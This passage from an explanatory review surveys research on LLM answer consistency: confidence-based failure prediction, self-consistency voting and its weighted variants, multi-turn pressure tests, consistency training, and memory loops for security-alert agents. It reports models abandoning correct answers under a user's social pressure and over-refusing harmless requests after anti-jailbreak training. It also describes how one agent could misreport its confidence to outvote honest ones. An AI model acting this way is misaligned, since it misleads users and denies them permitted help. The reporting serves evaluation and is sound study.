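| Agreement between closing messages | 3 | 0.60 |

These averages are optimistic because they use the best variant of each method for each model and set of tasks, chosen after the results were known. Even so, self-assessment performed much closer to agreement than it did in Mehta's study. It also needed only one extra request, in which the model read the record of its run and judged whether it had succeeded. Agreement between closing messages was probably less useful because the messages don't always match the outcome.

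No method predicted errors well in every test. When a model was asked whether its run had succeeded, the probability it assigned to "True" had an AUROC of 0.85 in one telephone-company test and 0.23 in one airline test. Results for scores based on token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the scores from each step. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, averaging over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first step gave 0.23. Bouchard and Chauhan also adapted several versions of SAUP to their data, but the best averaged only 0.43 on the customer-service tasks. They do not consider this a direct test of the original method.

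Agreement between runs was a poor predictor of success when an agent was usually wrong. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telephone tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs. Agreement between outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34 on these tasks, which means that failed runs tended to agree with each other more than successful ones did. Many of these estimates are imprecise because there were only 50 airline tasks and 114 telephone tasks, but they are a good reason to test a confidence score on the intended model and tasks before relying on it.

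#### Proposals without results on agents

*Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, proposes a method that would combine each step's confidence with the previous step's and reduce the result if a tool returned something the model did not expect. The method would also look for patterns such as a sudden drop. In one example, the agent's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.61 at one step of a failed run and then recovers, so the average is still 0.88.

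Mao has not yet tested the complete method on agents. The reported calibration error of 3.6% comes from mathematical reasoning without tools. A separate pilot study detected failures in household tasks with an AUROC of 0.88, but it used patterns in the agents' actions rather than confidence scores.

Developers could also train a model to report its confidence more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier training of this kind rewarded accurate confidence in a single answer, not in the eventual success of a long task. Bouchard and Chauhan note that they scored only finished runs, so their results do not show whether an agent would do better if it stopped or asked for help when its confidence fell.

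## Trials of voting and confidence-weighted answers

A simple remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model the same question many times and take a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. The prompt includes worked examples so that the model will reason step by step, and random sampling varies the reasoning from one response to the next. Software then extracts only the final answer from each response and returns the most common one.

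With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues reasoned that there are often several ways to reach the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

### What a vote can correct

Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. A majority of three independent runs is right if at least two of them are, which has probability

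$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

Voting therefore raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 78%, but if it starts at 40%, as in the earlier example, voting lowers it to 35%. The table shows the accuracy with more runs, and how often two separate votes on the same question give different results.

| Runs per vote | Accuracy (70% model) | Two votes differ | Accuracy (40% model) | Two votes differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
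| 1 | 70% | 42% | 40% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% | 35% | 46% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| 11 | 92% | 14% | 25% | 37% |

Both models become more consistent, but the second one does so by repeating the wrong answer. Voting stabilises whichever answer is most common.

Voting can help even a model that is right only 40% of the time, if its wrong answers differ from run to run. If the model gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, and software breaks ties at random, a vote among three runs is right 47% of the time.

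In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting on all 198 difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond, with 64 samples for each. Compared with a single answer, voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These percentages include tiny losses, such as a fall from 2% to 0%. Since overall accuracy still rose, the average gain must have been larger than the average loss.

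Agreement among samples did not predict which questions voting would harm. Even where Llama's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. However, when Bahuguna stopped sampling after eight answers if at least three-quarters of them matched, Qwen's average fell from 64 samples to 40, and its accuracy hardly changed.

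### Giving confident answers more weight

A plain vote gives a careful answer and a wild guess the same weight. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) proposed Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), which gives confident answers more weight. The model rates its confidence in each answer after producing it. Software turns these ratings into weights with the same softmax formula that turns token scores into probabilities, and returns the answer with the largest total weight. Here the temperature $T$ controls how much differences in confidence affect the weights, not how the model samples its answers. A very high $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, as in a plain vote.

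Suppose five runs label a login alert. Three label it benign, with confidence scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and two label it suspicious, with scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

| Rule | Benign | Suspicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 3 | 2 | Benign |
| Sum of the scores | 1.65 | 1.85 | Suspicious |
| CISC with $T = 1$ | 0.51 | 0.49 | Benign |
| CISC with $T = 0.1$ | 0.04 | 0.96 | Suspicious |

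The weighting has corrected the majority's mistake if the login was an attack, but it has replaced a right answer with a wrong one if the user was travelling and the two confident runs misread the evidence. The result also depends on $T$, which Taubenfeld and colleagues set using a tenth of their questions.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models on four sets of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. The best confidence score, P(True), was the probability the model gave to the token "1" when asked to mark its response 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The table shows how many plain votes it took, on average, to match ten weighted ones.

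| Source of confidence | Plain votes needed to match ten weighted ones | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher than wrong answer to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 18.6 | 0.030 | 62.3% |
| Probability of the whole response | 14.6 | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| Stated score, 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Stated score, 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for weighting votes. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right on 95% of its attempts at easy questions and 5% of its attempts at hard ones. If it reports those percentages as its confidence in each answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers to any one question get the same weight, so the scores can't change the vote. Weighted voting needs scores that rank right answers above wrong ones *to the same question*. The last column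 measures how well each score does this.

P(True) cut the number of samples by 46% but improved accuracy only slightly. With ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by an average of 1.1% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 70.0% to 70.8%. Plain voting improves slowly at this point, so it would need many more samples to match even a small gain. If the server reuses its stored computation for the response, the rating adds only about 20 input tokens and one output token, but P(True) also requires access to token probabilities.

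Wang and colleagues scored 74.1% on GSM8K when they weighted each vote by the probability of the response, and 74.4% when they did not. The probabilities were too similar to affect the vote much. In CISC, lowering the softmax temperature $T$ magnifies such small differences.

### Stopping weak reasoning early

Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation when models write long reasoning. For example, *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 68% to 82%, but took 511 extra attempts per question and 100 million extra tokens.

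Their method, DeepConf, stops attempts that seem likely to fail. It calculates the model's confidence at each token from the probabilities $P_1, \ldots, P_k$ of the $k$ likeliest tokens:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_j.$$

$C$ is 0.69 when two candidates have probabilities of 50% each, and 2.31 when they have 99% and 1%, because the unlikely second candidate contributes a large value. DeepConf averages $C$ over a moving window of 2,048 tokens, so a stretch of uncertain reasoning stands out even if the rest of the attempt is confident.

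For each question, the model first completes 16 attempts. DeepConf finds the lowest window average in each attempt and uses these values to set a threshold. The stricter version sets it high enough that only about the best 10% of attempts would pass. DeepConf then stops any new attempt as soon as its window average falls below the threshold. It takes a confidence-weighted vote among the finished attempts and ends sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weight or the total reaches 512 attempts.

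| Model and mathematics contest | Plain vote among 512 | Strict DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |

DeepConf uses fewer tokens than a full vote partly because it stops once the answers agree, which a plain vote could do too. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used 323 million tokens for the full vote and 49 million with DeepConf. A single attempt at each question would take about 0.63 million, so DeepConf used 78 times as many tokens to raise accuracy from 91.8% to 97.9%.

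Fu and colleagues also tested filtering after all 512 attempts had finished. GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% on AIME 2025 when the vote included only the 10% of attempts with the most confident endings, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote. The contest has 30 problems, so the gain is less than one problem. They repeated the experiment 64 times, which shows that the result doesn't depend on which attempts were drawn, but not that it would hold on other problems. On the HMMT contest, the same filter lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%, which they attribute to overconfidence in wrong answers. Keeping 90% of the attempts avoided the loss but brought no gain.

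*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) gives some support for stopping uncertain attempts. It shows that two 8-billion-parameter models reached steady, high confidence early when they were right, while their wrong attempts ran longer and had fluctuating confidence. But this pattern helps a vote only if it also distinguishes right from wrong attempts at the same question.

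### Later comparisons

Other researchers' tests suggest that most of DeepConf's gain in accuracy comes from strict filtering. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) presents a method that also considers how confidence changes during an attempt. The method improved on plain voting by 5.4%, on DeepConf's weighted voting without filtering by 4.8%, and on DeepConf with strict filtering by only 1.7%. DeepConf's weights alone had therefore added little. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which used 128 attempts per question, DeepConf's scores also barely changed voting results unless the filter kept only 10% of attempts.

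The largest negative result comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five question sets, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

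This result conflicts less with the one for CISC than it seems to. Althoubi's question sets had between 83 and 500 questions, too few to reliably detect a gain of about 1%, whereas three of the four sets used to test CISC had 5,000 or more. Althoubi also didn't test filtering. Together, the studies suggest that weighting a small number of answers brings at most a small improvement.

Voting improves accuracy less as models improve. On one mathematics test, Althoubi found that taking eight samples instead of one raised accuracy by 3.5 points for models that did not write long reasoning and 1.1 points for models that did. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, but the reasoning models made fewer errors to begin with. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that modern models' gains level off after a few samples and sometimes reverse, while the computation required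 keeps rising in proportion to the number of samples.

The gains for agents are also small, as they were when Mehta took votes over whole runs. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best version of DeepConf completed 43.8% of one set of web tasks, compared with 43.2% for a plain vote.

### Keeping an answer under pressure

Voting addresses differences between separate runs, but a model can also change its answer within one conversation. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this, MT-Consistency, with 700 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, history and common sense. After a model answers correctly, a scripted user challenges it eight times.

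One of the eight messages asks whether the model is sure, and another tells it to think again. The others suggest a wrong answer, express disappointment, insult the model, claim expertise, say that most people disagree, or pretend that the model has already agreed with a wrong answer. None contains any evidence. In one experiment, the user repeats a single message eight times, and in the other, the user sends all eight in random order.

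#### The position-weighted score

Li and colleagues wanted a measure that penalises early changes more than late ones. If $s_i$ is 1 when the model's answer is right after the $i$th challenge and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

$$s_1 + 0.45\,s_2 + 0.45^2 s_3 + \cdots + 0.45^7 s_8.$$

The maximum is about 1.82. With all eight messages in random order, GPT-4o scored 1.69, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.51 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 1.25.

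The weights fall so quickly that the first challenge counts for more than the other seven combined. A model that gives in once and immediately recovers scores 0.82, while one that resists the first challenge and then gives wrong answers to the end scores 1.00. This ordering makes sense if the user will act on the first reply, but not if the user waits until the end of the conversation.

#### Confidence in the conversation history

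Li and colleagues propose Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG) as a remedy. The model begins every reply with "The correct answer:" and its choice. Software computes a confidence score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in that phrase, and stores it in the conversation history with the question and answer. The model generates its next reply from the whole history, including the scores.

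The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy after each challenge, with and without CARG, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's for comparison.

| Challenge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with CARG | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% | 75.4% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 74.0% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 71.3% | 74.3% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 74.9% | 48.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% | 75.7% | 64.1% |
| 6 | 70.9% | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| 7 | 71.1% | 75.1% | 64.7% |
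| 8 | 71.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |

These percentages appear to count all 700 questions, including those the model got wrong at the start. GPT-4o initially answered about 78% correctly, so its average of 71.3% means it kept about 91% of its right answers. If its starting accuracy was the same with CARG, its average of 74.8% means it kept about 96%, and CARG prevented about half of the losses. The team says on its project page, *CARG*, that all six original models lost 10 to 35 points over the eight rounds, but GPT-4o lost only about 3 points between the first and last challenges.

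A warning that the user might try to provoke errors did not have the same effect. GPT-4o averaged 70.7% with the warning, slightly below its normal result.

It is less clear that the confidence scores themselves caused the improvement, because they varied little. GPT-4o's average score was between 0.97 and 0.99 in seven of the eight rounds. The scores were this high partly because four of the five tokens in the phrase are fixed words that the model is nearly certain to write. Even if the chosen letter has a probability of only 50%, the score is $0.5^{1/5}$, or about 0.87.

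Three members of the team later tested whether the scores matter. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave the same challenges to nine reasoning models and found no benefit from CARG. With GPT-5.1, they also replaced the real scores with random numbers between 0.5 and 1. The model kept 98.9% of its right answers with random scores, 98.3% with real ones and 98.5% with none. The researchers suggest that adding any number helps, but the differences are too small to show this, and GPT-5.1 had almost no room to improve. Confidence scores were poor at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.57.

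#### When the challenge is right

A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on MT-Consistency, because the test challenges only right answers. In ordinary use, some challenges are justified. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the user objects to every answer. If the model never changes an answer, it ends with 80 right. If it abandons 5% of its right answers but corrects 30% of its wrong ones, it ends with 82 right but scores lower on the benchmark.

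Li and colleagues agree that a model should correct an initial mistake, but say they chose to study only cases where its first answer is right. A developer who wants to use CARG would also need to test it on wrong first answers and on challenges that contain evidence. A good model would keep its answer when a user says only that most people disagree, but reconsider when the user supplies a document that contradicts the answer. A high confidence score from earlier in the conversation is no reason to ignore the document, because the model calculated that score before reading the document.

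### Weighting the answers of several agents

Voting also works among agents based on different models. Zheng and colleagues, whose experiments on seven communicating agents were described earlier, also proposed a confidence-weighted procedure called CP-WBFT. BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance, a system's ability to reach the right decision even if some of its parts behave arbitrarily, for example by sending different false messages to different neighbours. Classical protocols can guarantee this only if fewer than a third of the parts are faulty. Zheng and colleagues report success with six faulty agents out of seven.

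Each agent first compares its answer with those of the agents it can communicate with and adopts any answer with higher confidence than its own. The system then returns the answer with the highest *average* confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

Zheng and colleagues tried two sources of confidence scores. One was a number between 0 and 1 that the agent stated with its answer. The other was a probe, a small statistical model that estimates from the agent's internal activity whether its answer is right. They trained the probes on answers already marked as right or wrong.

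In one example, six agents gave the wrong answer to a problem about carnival tickets, each with a probe score of 0.005. The seventh gave the right answer with a score of 0.656, so the system chose that answer. The table shows how often the group's final decision was right on school mathematics problems and on XSTest, which checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests.

| Connections between agents | Mathematics, stated confidence | XSTest, stated confidence | Either test, probe |
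|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent to every other | 90% | 30% | 100% |
| Chain | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Star with a weak agent at the centre | 90% | 20% | 100% |

Stated confidence may have reduced accuracy on XSTest. A fully connected group made the right decision on 80% of these questions in the earlier test without confidence scores, compared with 30% in this test with them.

The probe's perfect results are weaker evidence than they seem. The "faulty" agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could, and none deliberately misreported its confidence. In the probe experiments, all six faulty agents used the same model. At the start, an average of exactly one agent in seven was right, as would happen if the strong model were always right and the weak one always wrong. The task was then mainly to decide which of two models' answers to accept. As before, each test had only ten questions,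 chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. A method with a true success rate of 74% would get all ten right about 5% of the time.

The results therefore don't overturn the classical limit, which covers deliberate deception. In the version that uses stated confidence, one dishonest agent could claim 1.0 and defeat six honest agents that reported 0.9, because averaging ignores how many agents support an answer. In Wang and colleagues' early experiments, adding up the probability weights for each answer gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, while averaging the same weights gave 22.1%.

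### Shared errors and misleading confidence

The earlier voting calculations assume independent errors. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall, but on a fifth of questions every run gives the same wrong answer. On the rest, each run is right 87.5% of the time. A majority vote over three runs is then right 76.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% if errors were independent, and adding more runs cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

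Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. They matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On one mathematics test, the smaller model's rate rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14%, so voting did not become less useful overall.

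Confidence scores may not identify the errors that remain. When one of Qwen2.5-7B's answers differed from its majority answer in Bahuguna's experiment, the model typically still gave the chosen letter hundreds of millions of times the probability of any other option. The model writes the letter after reasoning its way to an answer, so the probability shows how closely the letter follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is sound. Among samples for the same question, this measure did not separate right answers from wrong ones, so a vote weighted by it would give a run with faulty reasoning almost the same weight as a sound one.

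Reducing the weight of a suspiciously large majority can let a mistaken minority win. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of debate between agents, that multiplying the majority's weight by $\alpha$ makes $m$ agents act like $\alpha m$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, six agents have the influence of three, so four dissenters could outweigh them whether the six are right or share an error. A check against something outside the group, such as running the code the agents wrote or comparing competing summaries with the original document, can distinguish the two cases.

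## Training, memory and a report from deployment

Voting and confidence weighting are applied to answers the model has already produced. Developers can also try to prevent inconsistent answers, either by training the model to give the same answer when a question is reworded or by giving it information that determines the answer.

### Training against changes of wording

Ordinary instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. According to *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), it raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording in place. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes more direct methods. Some developers train the model on many paraphrases of each request. Others add a penalty for treating the paraphrases differently. If $x$ and $x'$ are two wordings of one question, the training then minimises

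$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\, D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x')\bigr)$$

where $L_{task}$ is the usual training loss, $D$ measures how far apart the model's probabilities are for the two wordings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty does not depend on which answer is right. A model that gave every question the same answer would reduce $D$ to zero, so the rest of the training has to keep the answers useful. Developers also have to decide which differences the model should ignore. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to respond alike despite changes in phrasing, prompt length or irrelevant details about the user. But in security work, two alerts that differ only in whether a login succeeded may need opposite verdicts.

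### Ignoring a user's wrong suggestion

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained five models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's remark that a wrong answer looks right. The model first answers the plain question. Training then makes it more likely to give that same answer when the prompt includes the cue:

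$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{cue}), \qquad y \text{ sampled from } p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{plain}).$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the model's original weights and $\theta$ the weights being trained. The model supplies the target answers, so nobody has to write them.

The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer a user suggested, and its accuracy on ordinary questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

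| Model | Avoided the suggestion, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

Accuracy held steady for the four Gemma models. Gemini's fell by 1.2 points, a little more than chance would usually produce, although Irpan and colleagues say the training did not harm accuracy.

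The training and test questions came from different datasets, so the effect of the training did carry over to new questions. But the cue in both training and testing was a user favouring a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training helps with ordinary rewording. The measure also counts only how often a model picked the suggested answer. It doesn't compare answers with and without the cue, so a model that switched to a different wrong answer would still count as having resisted.

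Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model to match the original model's internal activity instead of its words. This method minimises the average squared difference between the original model's activity on the plain question and the trained model's activity on the version with the cue. The resulting model resisted wrong suggestions about as well as one trained to match words.

Both methods can teach a model to ignore too much. When the researchers used the first one to make Gemini refuse disguised harmful requests, the model also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled them. In one test, the share fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training would reduce this problem. They also point out that if a model's plain answer is bad, the training makes it consistently bad.

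### Rewarding answers that agree

Systems that search for documents before answering have a second source of inconsistency, because a reworded question can bring back different documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from the bank Capital One and the University of Maryland, separates this source from the model's own inconsistency. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B's answers to different wordings of a question agreed 77.8% of the time when each wording triggered its own search. Agreement rose to 88.5% when all the wordings used the same documents, and the remaining disagreement came from the model.

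The researchers' remedy, Con-RAG, uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the answers. For each question, the model samples four answers to each of six paraphrases. The reward for an answer is its average similarity to answers given to the *other* paraphrases. Comparing each answer with all the answers to other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question, so the software compares each with only three, which takes 72. It measures similarity by counting shared words and short phrases, which is much faster than having a language model judge the meaning.

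Suppose 60% of the answers to the other paraphrases name one city and 40% name another. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and the rest 0, naming the first city earns a reward of 0.6 and naming the second earns 0.4, regardless of which is correct. The reward therefore strengthens whichever answer is already most common. To counter this, the researchers added a reward for accuracy on questions with short answers. On questions that need long answers, they instead penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

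The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the first four datasets, which have short answers, accuracy is the share of the model's answers that contain the reference answer. For the last two, another language model judged accuracy.

| Dataset | Agreement between wordings, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% | 91.3% | 74% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% | 73.6% | 42% | 48% |
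| MuSiQue | 48.2% | 72.3% | 12% | 25% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% | 77.8% | 37% | 40% |
| ELI5 | 62.8% | 72.7% | 74% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 53.2% | 59.3% | 61% | 59% |

Agreement rose on every dataset, but the accuracy results are less certain. Nearly all the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests that each dataset had about 100 questions. With so few questions, the four-point rise on ELI5 and the two-point fall on Natural Questions could both be due to chance.

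Stricter scoring makes the gains look larger. On TriviaQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose 21 points, from 56% to 77%, but the share that contained it rose only nine points. Much of the improvement in exact matches therefore came from giving the answer in the expected form. A test with a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, shows this more clearly. When the researchers rewarded only agreement, the model became more consistent and its exact matches rose from 42% to 51.5%. Its factual accuracy barely improved, since the share of answers containing the reference rose only from 58% to 59%.

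The researchers also trained on one of the long-answer datasets and tested on the other. Agreement rose by 6.7 points on ELI5 and 3.6 points on Natural Questions, about two-thirds of the gain from training on the same dataset. Accuracy stayed at 74% on ELI5 and fell from 61% to 57% on Natural Questions. This is reasonable evidence that the improvement in agreement carries over to new questions. But the same language model wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, and real users may phrase questions differently.

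Similar training also helped a model that scores how well a robot has carried out an instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) penalised the model for scoring the same robot movements differently when the instruction was reworded. This made the scores steadier and more accurate with all three methods of writing the paraphrases. Averaging the scores over several rewordings also helped and needs no training, but the model has to score every movement several times.

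### Security alerts near the boundary

Training a model to answer consistently can't supply a policy that nobody has written down. Diane Lin, whose login alert has served as an example throughout, argues in her talk for AI Engineer that inconsistent agents often lack a written policy. Lin co-founded Culminate, whose agent sorts security alerts. Datadog, which sells software that monitors computer systems, bought Culminate in 2026, and Lin now leads work there on agents that improve with use.

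In Lin's experience, the alerts whose verdicts flip are close to the boundary between benign and malicious, where human experts also disagree. In these cases, she says, the company's policy on what to report may be missing. Large companies receive failed login attempts constantly, and some want to hear about every one, while others would be flooded. She says evidence may also be missing, because an attacker who guesses a password and gets in looks the same at first as one who fails.

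She gives a similar example from hotel reviews, which a model has to label positive or negative. If a guest complains about something the hotel can't change, one hotel may want the review labelled positive because there is nothing to fix, while another may want it labelled negative so that it can look for improvements. Neither label is right until the hotel states its preference.

Yagubyan's office tasks partly support this explanation, since the agents were also less consistent when requests were vague. But Lin's conclusion that inconsistency usually isn't caused by the model goes further than her examples support. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), models repeatedly decided the same 50 compliance cases. A Qwen model repeated its decision on all 50, GPT-OSS on 43 and Claude Sonnet on 41. If ambiguous cases were the whole explanation, the models should have changed their decisions at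 similar rates, though Qwen may have decided every ambiguous case the same way each time, rightly or wrongly. A clearer policy also wouldn't help a model that changes its decision because it lacks knowledge.

Flips can also be a security weakness. QCon San Francisco's *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026), the abstract of a later talk by Lin, notes that attackers look for uncertain boundaries they can cross.

### Sending disagreements to a person

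Lin's remedy adapts active learning, an older method for making good use of limited human attention. A developer trains a classifier, runs it on unlabelled cases and asks a person to label only the most informative ones. The developer then retrains the classifier with the new labels and repeats the process. Two common ways to choose the cases are uncertainty sampling, which picks cases where the classifier's probability is near 50%, and query by committee, which picks cases on which several classifiers disagree.

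Lin prefers disagreement to a language model's own uncertainty scores, because her team found that the scores were unreliable and that a model could be confident and wrong. She gives no figures for this comparison. Mehta's tests on a search agent support her preference, though Bouchard and Chauhan found only a small difference between agreement and self-assessment. Lin's committee can consist of several runs of one model, so a developer doesn't need to maintain several models.

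She also replaces most of the retraining with two kinds of memory. Episodic memory stores past cases with the verdicts people gave them. Semantic memory stores facts and rules. The loop works as follows:

1. The agent judges each alert several times, and software compares the verdicts.
2. The agent looks for similar past cases in episodic memory and uses their verdicts as a reference.
3. If it finds no similar case, or its verdicts still differ, a person reviews the alert.
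4. The person's verdict becomes another past case. If the person can also explain the reason, it becomes a rule in semantic memory.

One of Lin's rules concerns password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The rule labels a spray benign if no login succeeds and malicious if one does. "Benign" means the customer doesn't need to act, even if an attacker made the failed attempts.

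Recording a past case takes less work than writing a rule because nobody has to explain the decision. Past cases are most useful for recurring alerts, which in security are often false alarms. Rules can cover alerts that don't resemble any earlier case, and they help human reviewers label alerts consistently with one another.

### What the test of 93 alerts measured

Lin's team tested episodic memory by running the agent three times on each of 93 real alerts. The share of alerts that received conflicting verdicts fell from about a quarter without memory to about 10% with it. Some of the alerts that still received conflicting verdicts had no similar past case, and on others the agent consulted one but its verdicts still differed.

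These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and Lin gives only rounded percentages, which correspond to roughly 23 alerts before and 9 after. As AI Engineer notes in its written version of the talk, the test measured consistency, not correctness. Lin also reports no figures for consistency or accuracy after people reviewed the remaining alerts, so the result covers only part of the loop.

Three runs are too few to find most of the unstable alerts. If an alert receives its less common verdict with probability $m$, the chance that $k$ independent runs include both verdicts is

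$$1 - m^k - (1-m)^k.$$

| How often the less common verdict appears | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 48% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

If a model gives an alert the minority verdict in 10% of runs, a three-run test will produce conflicting verdicts only 27% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take 29 runs.

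The 25% figure could therefore arise in very different ways. If the verdict on a third of the alerts were a coin toss and the rest never changed, the disputed alerts would be the difficult ones, and reviewers should concentrate on them. If instead every alert had a minority verdict on about 9% of runs, the disputed alerts would be no more unstable than the others, and the test would have picked them out by chance.

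The choice of alerts for the second test also matters. Lin says that some alerts still disagreed "after the second thought", which suggests that the agent may have consulted memory only for alerts that were already disputed. Some of those would have received matching verdicts on a second attempt even without memory. If each verdict were random, with both outcomes equally likely, three runs would still agree a quarter of the time. If the disputed alerts had a minority verdict on 16% of runs, only 40% of them would appear disputed again, which would explain the whole fall from 25% to 10% without memory. If the team instead reran all 93 alerts with memory, the test avoids this problem, and the fall is larger than chance would usually produce. Repeating the test without memory would show how much of the change memory caused.

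### Past cases with the wrong verdict

Lin's agent treats an earlier verdict as guidance, so its decisions depend on whether that verdict was right. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar benefits in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They paraphrased nine public policies and selected 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved on some of four tries and denied on others. These requests resemble the borderline alerts for which Lin uses memory.

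The researchers showed each model three past cases that were near-copies of the request, and changed only the decisions recorded for them. They instructed the models to decide by the written rules, which stayed the same throughout. DeepSeek's approval rate was 41.7 percentage points higher when the past cases were marked "approve" than when they were marked "deny". For GPT-5.6 Luna, the difference was 32.7 points. On policies the researchers invented, it ranged from 31 to 54 points across three models.

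In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update had removed an advertised feature. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours and left other requests to discretion. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request once in six tries. The researchers then showed it three similar requests that deserved denial, including one from a customer banned for cheating. The model never approved the new request when the records listed those three as denied, but approved it all six times when the records wrongly listed them as approved. Its answers were therefore more consistent with the wrong records than with no records.

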